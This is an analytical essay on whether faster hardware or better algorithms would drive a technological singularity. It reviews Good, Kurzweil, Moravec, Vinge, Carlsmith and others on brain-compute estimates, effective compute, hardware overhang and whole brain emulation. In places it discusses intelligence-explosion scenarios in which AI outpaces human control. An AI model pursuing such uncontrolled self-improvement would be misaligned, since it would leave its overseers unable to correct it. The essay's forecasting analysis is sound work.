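# Moore's Law or Better Algorithms: What Would Drive a Technological Singularity

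## What would drive a singularity: faster computers or better algorithms

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or control, usually because machines have become more intelligent than the people who built them. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis, Chalmers (2010) traces the word to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. People who take the prospect seriously have long disagreed about what would cause it. Many early forecasters focused on hardware. They saw that computers were getting exponentially faster and expected machine intelligence to arrive once computers were fast enough.

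Chalmers, by contrast, thought the biggest obstacle to AI was software rather than computer speed, because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms (the procedures a computer follows, including those by which it learns). The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, likewise suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that Moore's law would not solve. If better algorithms are enough, machine intelligence could rise steeply on existing chips, whereas progress that depends on more and better chips would have to wait for factories that take years to build.

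### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, began with the cost of each component on a chip. This cost is high when a chip has few components, because the silicon and the package cost about the same however little they hold, and when it has too many, because more of the chips come out defective. It is lowest at some number in between. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at about 50, observed that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The evidence was thin, since Moore had drawn a line through five points, the earliest from 1959, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

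Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that chip complexity had kept doubling about every year, a 65,000-fold increase since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to the "cleverness" of engineers, who had found ways to use less of the surface for wiring and insulation and more for working components. Perhaps only another factor of four could still be gained this way, so Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. People now use "Moore's law" to mean this revised version, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost.

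Moore's law describes how many parts fit on a chip, not how much computing a dollar buys or how well a program uses that computing. Hardware and ideas are also not fully separate, because by Moore's own account, ingenuity in design contributed more to the early growth in parts per chip than either larger chips or finer lines did.

### Two meanings of "singularity"

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) extrapolated from past trends to predict the singularity. He held that technology as a whole advances exponentially and that the rate of progress itself doubles about every decade, so the twenty-first century would see some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He described the Singularity as the nearly vertical stretch of this exponential curve, where change is so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec both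 used trends in computing power to predict when machine intelligence would arrive.

The statistician I. J. Good had offered a different argument decades earlier. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. If humans designed the first one, it could therefore design a machine better than itself, and each successor could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

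Only Good's argument needs a feedback loop, because it depends entirely on machines designing better machines. Kurzweil also says that each generation of tools helps to make the next, but he uses this to explain the shape of the curve. His forecast requires only that the curve continue, even if human engineers do all the work. The two views can also conflict. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who extends today's Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is assuming that the new intelligence won't change the pace.

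Good's reasoning has a gap, however, because a sequence of ever better machines can still level off if each improvement is smaller or harder to find than the last. An explosion requires the loop to return at least as much as goes into it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) states that progress accelerates only if doubling the inputs to the loop more than doubles the output. The next doubling then arrives sooner because it has more than twice the resources behind it.

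The feedback loop can also run through hardware instead of algorithms, as in the "speed explosion" Chalmers describes. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years and AIs of human level take over processor design. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. Yudkowsky published a version of this argument in 1996 and later marked it obsolete. The sum is finite only if thinking is the only slow step in making a processor, and it isn't, because manufacturing also takes time.

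Davidson and colleagues take such delays into account by distinguishing three loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other techniques. The main delay is the three months or so that it takes to train a new leading model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Manufacturers must then bring the new technology into their factories and produce a stock of the chips, which takes many months.
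- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

In a software intelligence explosion, the software loop alone drives the explosion while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. This would be the most sudden kind of intelligence explosion. The relation between algorithms and computing power also matters most for this kind, because algorithms would have to keep improving without growth in computing power.

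### Training, algorithmic progress and effective compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model reads an enormous quantity of text and predicts, piece by piece, what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, called the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model skills such as solving scientific problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful assistant. Both stages consist of arithmetic steps called floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and the number used to train a model is its training compute. Developers also use computing power for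 trial runs that test research ideas, but this experiment compute does not count towards the training compute of the released model.

More training compute generally yields a more capable model. That regularity gives researchers a way to put a number on better software, which is otherwise hard to measure. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI development, explains the method. Plot capability against training compute and draw the line. Now introduce an improvement, such as a better network design or cleaner training data. The line shifts to the left, because the same capability now costs less compute, and the size of the shift is the compute efficiency gain. If a model that used to need 300 units of compute now needs 100, the gain is 3×. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Effective compute combines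 the two sources of improvement:

effective compute = training compute × accumulated compute efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and, a year later, trains another with four times as much compute and methods three times as efficient. Effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12 times, so the second model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced from 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. Compute gets log 4 / log 12, or 56%, and algorithms get log 3 / log 12, or 44%. These shares are proportional to the number of doublings, which was two for compute and about 1.6 for efficiency.

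Davidson and colleagues estimate that each thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced one jump as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. If effective compute grows 12× a year, such a jump takes 2.8 years. It would take five years with compute growth alone, and a little over six with algorithmic progress alone. Estimates of how much each actually contributes are so far mostly rough judgements. *My picture of the present in AI*, a survey of the state of AI research, offers a guess that algorithms account for around 60% or 80% of overall progress.

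The first of two complications with this multiplication is that published estimates of "algorithmic" gains usually include gains from better data. The Epoch AI essay attributes most of the improvement to data. Some of those gains depend on uncounted computing power that someone else used. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger predecessor BERT for 3% of the training compute, which looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold. But it learned from BERT's outputs, so BERT had to be trained first.

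The other complication is that the line may tilt as well as shift if an innovation is scale-dependent, meaning that its compute efficiency gain grows with training compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up figures for Mixture of Experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. The technique might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A developer who already knew the technique and bought more chips would then record a rising efficiency gain without any new ideas. Part of the 44% in the worked example would therefore come from more hardware.

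### Four growth rates

People who compare "hardware" with "algorithms" may mean any of several quantities. The first yearly figure in the table is equivalent to a doubling every two years, and the rest are invented.

| Growth rate | What it measures | Where growth comes from | Example, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips | Computing speed per dollar | Better chip design and manufacturing | 1.4× |
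| Total stock of AI chips | Computing power of all AI chips in existence | Better chips and more of them | 2× |
| Compute per training run | FLOP spent on training one leading model | Better chips, bigger budgets, longer runs | 4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Capability per FLOP of training | Better algorithms and data | 3× |

Price-performance is the measure closest to the old argument from Moore's law. Kurzweil preferred it to transistor counts because it also captures improvements in how computers are organised. In this example, algorithms have more than three times as many doublings a year as price-performance, but fewer than training compute, by a ratio of about four to five. Training compute can grow faster than price-performance because developers spend more. If chips get only 1.4 times better per dollar, a fourfold increase in compute needs a budget 2.9 times as large. So a finding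 that compute has contributed more than algorithms to recent AI models does not vindicate Moore's law, since most of compute's contribution may come from higher spending.

The stock of chips limits the computing available for training runs, experiments and customers' everyday use of models. If the largest training run grows 4× a year and the stock grows 2×, the run's share doubles annually, and a run that began with 1% of the world's AI computing would need all of it within seven years. Growth in training compute must eventually slow to the growth rate of the stock. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock barely grows, so all of the acceleration has to come from gains in algorithmic efficiency.

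Removing the hardware rows from the table and keeping the 3× would represent that case only if algorithmic efficiency grew independently of hardware, which is disputed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows algorithmic progress too. This assumption excludes a software-only singularity from the outset. The model shows what follows if algorithms depend on compute in this way, but it is not by itself evidence that they do.

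### The binding factor

An explosion depends more on which input is limiting progress than on which is growing faster. The limiting input, or binding factor, is the one that would speed progress most if there were more of it.

The input that limits progress need not be the one that grows fastest. For example, a laboratory's researchers might produce 100 ideas worth testing each month, while its chips can test only 20. A year later, with AI assistance, the researchers produce 300 ideas a month, and the chips can test 30. Ideas have tripled, but the number tested has grown only by half because chips still limit testing. The slowest-growing input is not always the limit, however. Managers spend more on whatever is in short supply, so an input may grow quickly because it limits progress. Growth rates alone are therefore not enough to identify the limiting input.

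Real research is probably less rigid than this, since researchers who are short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour then speeds progress by 46% and doubling compute by 37%, so labour is narrowly the binding factor. Yet if labour grew 1.2× in a year and compute 3×, nearly all the acceleration would have come from compute. A record of past growth is therefore direct evidence only of what each input has contributed, not of what adding more of it would contribute.

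Once AI can do the research, it matters a great deal how progress depends on labour and chips. Suppose automation multiplies research labour a thousandfold while the chips stay the same. By Greenblatt's formula, if it held that far, progress would speed up about 45-fold, but in the rigid laboratory, where chips were already the constraint, it would not speed up at all.

Researchers cannot halt hardware progress worldwide to see how algorithms would advance without it, so the evidence is indirect. Extrapolation arguments project hardware trends to a threshold such as the computing power of a brain, and hardware records show whether those trends have held. Tests of old and new algorithms on the same machine isolate the effect of software, but usually on well-defined problems far from general intelligence. For AI itself, researchers fit statistical models to data on released systems. Epoch AI's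 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this method to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year. Training experiments, mostly at small scale, can show which innovations produce such gains, and growth models calculate what the gains would imply if AI did the research. Surveys collect expert judgement where measurements are unavailable. The most direct evidence comes from inside AI companies, but it is also the hardest to check. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

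## The argument from cheap computing power to a singularity

The case for expecting a singularity from hardware trends has three premises:

1. Computing power equal to a human brain's will become cheap within a few decades.
2. Once such power is cheap, software with human-level intelligence will follow before long.
3. Human-level AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

Adding up the waiting times gives a date. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of the first two premises to Moravec, Vinge and Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning. As they word it, the software probably takes no more than two decades once the hardware is cheap, so human-level AI arrives before 2060. The first premise is an extrapolation, and the third is Good's argument, with the same gap. Critics usually attack the second, because people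 can have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think.

### From faster machines to cleverer ones

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) defended the second premise using the history of AI. He argued that AI programs improve about as fast as their makers get faster computers. With 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), a vision program could track a white line. With 100 MIPS it could follow a road, and with 10,000 it could pick out objects in a cluttered bin. Programs for reading print and recognising speech had improved in a similar way as computers got faster.

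The years from 1960 to 1990 looked like a counterexample, because computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful while AI seemed to stand still. Moravec argued that AI researchers had received almost none of the new power. As prices fell, they bought cheaper machines and more of them, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. After that, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive across the country.

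In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) thought the sample was biased. He noted that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they considered those fields short of computing power, and had worked instead on problems they believed were held back by a shortage of knowledge. Progress in chess, vision and speech would naturally follow the hardware, but we can infer little from it about the other problems. Moravec answered that the researchers had misjudged their problems, since most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge. He conceded that other shortages would appear if someone gave a few researchers vast computers overnight, but he thought computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances".

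Moravec made this precise with a small model. A thousand researchers have ordinary workstations, computing costs halve every year, and brain-level power reaches their desks in year 20. If the funders dismiss all but ten researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers, those ten have brain-level power by year 14. Moravec doubted that they could use it, because discovery takes much trial and error and ten people can make few attempts. Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and machines. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became affordable. Greenblatt's later formula, which has exponents for labour and compute, is an attempt to supply what Hanson asked for.

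Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied on the same trend with less argument. He based his forecast "largely" on the steady progress of hardware and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the software to be difficult to develop, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

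Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants accepted Moravec's earlier estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assume, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the runaway would never begin. Vinge's later *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) presented the singularity as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential hardware growth lasts long enough to produce successors to humanity.

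### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil offered his law of accelerating returns as a reason for the trend to last. It combines two feedback loops. Each generation of tools helps to make the next, and a technology's success attracts money, so the resources behind it grow along with its power.

Kurzweil put the loops into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the spending on computation. With a and b as constants, the model is:

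V = a × W

rate of increase of W = b × N × V

Substituting the first line into the second shows that knowledge grows at a proportional rate of a × b × N. If spending is constant, so is this rate, and computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and computing power grows double exponentially. Kurzweil thought he saw this pattern in the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

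No single technology can sustain such a curve for long. Kurzweil accepted that each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the method exhausts its potential, but he claimed that a new technology then takes over. Integrated circuits were already the fifth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next. Moore's law could therefore fail without undermining the forecast, provided that a successor was ready.

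The equations make the strong assumption that ideas never get harder to find. A given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, and each addition is as useful as the last. The chip industry's record contradicts this. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites an economic study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Companies had to put vastly more people and money into research to sustain Moore's law. If that growing effort stands in for N, Kurzweil's model implies that progress should have sped up roughly in step with it, but the pace only held steady.

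### How much computing the brain does

The first premise needs a target, and Moravec took his from the eye. The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue that detects edges and motion, and engineers had written robot vision programs that do something similar. His calculation had three steps:

- The retina delivers about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second.
- A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
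- The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec tried to support his estimate of the brain's computing power with an example from chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

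Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the peer commentary, doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain. The retina is flat and highly specialised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would lower Moravec's figure by a factor of 10 to 100. Sandberg also made his own rough calculation from the signals that pass between columns of cortical cells, which gave 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec gave an evolutionary argument for using volume. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so evolution should maximise useful computation per unit of volume rather than per cell. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than average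 brain tissue.

Kurzweil based his estimate on the brain's neural connections rather than on the retina. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He considered this conservatively high and thought errors hardly mattered, because exponential growth would make up for a hundredfold underestimate in about six years.

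The most careful study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, came two decades later. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. The functional method, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. The limit method derives an upper bound from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. A fourth method, which Carlsmith treated only briefly, starts from the rate at which the brain's parts communicate.

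Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would do, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He gave the functional estimates less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. All these numbers are estimates of how much computing power would be sufficient, not how much is necessary, since a machine might perform the same tasks more efficiently than a brain does. The machine would also need enough memory, fast enough connections and, above all, the right software.

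### What the hardware forecasts got right

Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000 and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the reduced precision common in AI. The table shows each estimate of the brain's computing power divided by that speed.

| Source | Basis | Operations per second | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | 0.05 |
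| Carlsmith, central judgement | Mainly the brain's mechanisms | 10¹⁵ | 0.5 |
| Sandberg | Signals between cortical columns | 10¹⁶ | 5 |
| Kurzweil | Connections between neurons | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | The brain's mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.005 to 50 |

By any of these estimates, a small company can now afford brain-level computing power. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030. The B200 delivers about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for each $1,000 of its price, which is within a factor of two of that target. This was a very good forecast for one made three decades ahead, although the comparison slightly overstates the chip's performance per dollar, because it leaves out the rest of the computer and because AI chips reach such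 speeds only on highly regular arithmetic.

Kurzweil's forecast did worse. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023, but the B200 provides about 350 times less than that per $1,000. If price-performance doubles every two years, making up the difference will take 17 more years. His forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected them to reach the same speed by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012. Governments can get a faster supercomputer by buying a larger machine, whereas the $1,000 forecast depended on price-performance continuing to double every year. At the slower pace, errors in the brain estimate matter more than Kurzweil allowed. An error of a factor of 100 shifts the date by 13 years instead of six, and Carlsmith's full range corresponds to about 27 years.

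The larger forecasts are still unresolved. Vinge's window ends in 2030. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. Even if AI meets the 2029 date, that alone will not prove the second premise, because the software might have come from something other than cheap chips.

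### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known version of the software objection in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). They argued that Kurzweil's timetable would "absolutely require" a massive acceleration in scientific understanding of the human brain. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, summarizes their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). In that summary, their argument is that human-level AI needs software, which can come only from a detailed science of the brain, a copy of a brain, or a design from scratch. A science of the brain will come slowly because of what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake, meaning that each level of understanding uncovers a more complicated level beneath it. A copy will not work without an understanding of how the copied parts behave.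 Research on designs from scratch faces the same brake and has shown no exponential improvement.

Kurzweil complained that Allen had not engaged with his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he said he had written the book specifically to answer such criticisms, including the charges that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. He had never claimed that hardware was enough. In a 2001 essay, he called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its design. In an exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he said this work was much further along than most people realised.

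Moravec had already given a reason to think that the brain's design is simpler than the brain itself. The human genome contains only a few billion bits, far too few to specify each connection among 100 billion neurons. Much of the brain must therefore consist of regular structures that learning later shapes. If so, an engineer could reproduce the structures and the learning process without understanding every resulting circuit. This weakens the argument for a complexity brake, although even a simple design can be very hard to discover.

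AI Impacts considered the dispute unresolved because Allen and Greaves made only qualitative claims about the speed of progress. Words like "slow" and "far" are too vague to show whether a field will reach its goal by 2045. Events have since favoured the third route. Developers built today's general AI systems by training large networks on data, without a detailed science of the brain or a copy of one. Allen and Greaves underestimated that route. Kurzweil mentioned it but thought copying the brain was more promising.

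### Whether the growth can last

Exponential curves in nature usually flatten. Thorstad cites the physicist Theodore Modis on this point and gives the example of world population. In 1960, a well-known model fitted past growth and projected an infinite population by 2026, when the actual population is a little over eight billion. Kurzweil replies that a species runs out of food and space, whereas a technology can switch to a new method when the old one is exhausted. The distinction is fair, but the evidence for it is four earlier changes of computing technology, which don't guarantee a fifth.

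Thorstad mainly disputes the third premise. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has shown they would then improve themselves through many further orders of magnitude. He first argues that such sustained growth would be extraordinary, so claims that it will happen need extraordinary evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect a slowdown.

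- Good ideas become harder to find, as they did in semiconductors.
- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest cannot shrink at all, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.
- Physical limits intervene. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
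- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. The number of transistors on leading chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

For the last point, Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. How much this weakens the argument for a singularity depends on how the gains are measured. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the stronger player's expected advantage by ten, so a player whose rating rises linearly improves their odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Linear gains on such a scale may be enough for an intelligence explosion.

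The criticism of particular arguments for an explosion is stronger. To support the idea that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned from hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he claimed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If so, machines that took over the design work could set off a speed explosion like the one Chalmers described. But the design effort had in fact risen enormously, so the historical record does not show what a fixed group of designers could achieve.

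These objections lower confidence in a very long explosion more than in a short one. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Diminishing returns also don't rule out acceleration, because AI could add research effort faster than ideas become harder to find. Researchers use growth models to try to determine which effect is larger.

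### Hardware overhang and the speed of the transition

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that if critics of the second premise are right and software is the hard part, people have more to fear from a sudden singularity. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) sets out the reasoning from a talk that the two gave together.

They first found that the link between hardware and AI performance is real but weak in many fields. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. One explanation is that AI depends on rare insights that must come one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten, because each experiment has to wait for the results of the last.

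Shulman and Sandberg then asked how much hardware would be available when the first human-level AI appears, since more hardware would let it run faster, think more deeply or exist in more copies. If the software is ready before the hardware, the first such AI will need about the largest computer that anyone can afford. That will leave little capacity for more copies, and the explosion can at first grow only as fast as the hardware does.

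Now suppose that the software comes last. Hardware has by then improved past the level of the brain, so there is far more computing power than the first human-level AI needs. This is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. If price-performance doubles every two years and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware, the budget that would once have run a single AI can run 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which makes a sharp explosion possible.

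Early singularities should therefore be slower and late ones more abrupt. Optimists about software should expect an explosion that begins at the pace of Moore's law, while pessimists should expect a late, fast one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. He also considered a late singularity more dangerous, because it would follow long disappointment, catch most societies unprepared and reward moving first at the expense of safety. Slowing Moore's law could in principle reduce the overhang, but he questioned who would want to do so. Simulating a human brain would not necessarily avoid the problem either, since the neuroscience it requires could arrive last, while computing power keeps growing.

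The argument is sound within limits, but it treats hardware and software as separate ingredients that arrive on separate dates. In modern AI, as Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. This gives the second premise the mechanism it lacked in the 1990s. It also changes how much hardware matters, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

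Moravec partly anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy what they learned into every machine. Kurzweil made the same observation about his speech recognition software, which took years to train but seconds to download. Yet copying undermines Moravec's view that AI had to wait for a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain, because a developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run if millions of customers share the result.

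Copying also undermines the claim that hardware-limited AI would have no computing power to spare. The chips that trained the model are free once training ends, and the number of copies they can run is:

copies = training compute ÷ (training time × computing speed per copy)

Suppose the first human-level AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train over 100 days (8.6 million seconds) and then runs on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. The training computers would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, enough to run some 12,000 copies at once. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, they could still run about 120. This overhang comes from the size of the training run rather than a long wait for software, so it exists even when the developer has used every chip it could afford.

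That need not make the transition abrupt. Developers train a series of models, and if each is only somewhat better than the last, thousands of copies of a nearly human-level system will already be at work before the first human-level one appears. The surprise in the late scenario came from waiting for a missing insight, and here nobody is waiting for one. The copies must also share chips with experiments and the next training run. If nothing else changes, their number can grow afterwards only as fast as the supply of chips, much as Shulman and Sandberg expected. But if the copies find algorithms that let each run on less computing power, their number can grow on the same chips, and even a singularity that had to wait for hardware could be fast.

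## Brain emulation: computing capacity, storage and scanning resolution

Early forecasters followed three hardware trends: computing power, data storage and brain-scanning resolution. Whole brain emulation is the only route to machine intelligence that directly needs all three. It means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a computer model that behaves like the original. Anyone with a working model could copy it and run it faster on better hardware, so a single model could produce as many skilled minds as the world's computers could run.

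Emulation requires less understanding of the brain than Kurzweil's plan to copy its design. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap based on an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that engineers need a full inventory of the brain's parts and connections and the rules by which each part responds to signals, but not a theory of how the parts together produce intelligence.

The roadmap has three steps:

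- **Scanning:** Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope.
- **Interpretation:** Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other) and estimates how each one behaves.
- **Simulation:** A computer updates the state of all the neurons and synapses many times a second, and connects them to a simulated body and surroundings.

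### The requirements in the 2008 roadmap

Emulation is possible only if there is a level of detail below which the brain's workings can be ignored, just as a programmer can ignore the voltages inside a chip. Nobody knows where that level is. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven candidates, and most of the workshop's participants expected it to be between levels 4 and 6. The table gives the estimated needs at five levels, with the year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware if past trends continued. Processing has two dates, one based on the trend for supercomputers and the other on the trend for ordinary computers.

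| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Year | Processing (FLOP per second) | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | By 2008 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse | 8,000 | 2019 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 2019 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10⁶ | 2029 | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
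| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

The faster trend was too optimistic about level 4, since it implied that $1 million would buy enough computing capacity by 2019. At the B200's price, $1 million bought about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in 2024, a seventeenth of the requirement. The slower trend looks too pessimistic, because about four more doublings would close the gap.

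Memory has turned out to be a more serious problem than processing, the opposite of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected. About 500 B200 chips could in principle do the arithmetic for level 4, but storing 8,000 terabytes takes some 28,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each, the largest capacity listed by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They find the same imbalance for a mouse brain, which needs roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and one to two terabytes of memory. One leading chip is fast enough but holds less than a third of the data. Spreading the model over many chips creates another bottleneck, because the chips must constantly exchange signals.

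Scanning resolution was the requirement closest to being met in 2008. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Electron microscopes could already image dead tissue at this resolution. Further gains would have added little unless emulation depended on molecular detail.

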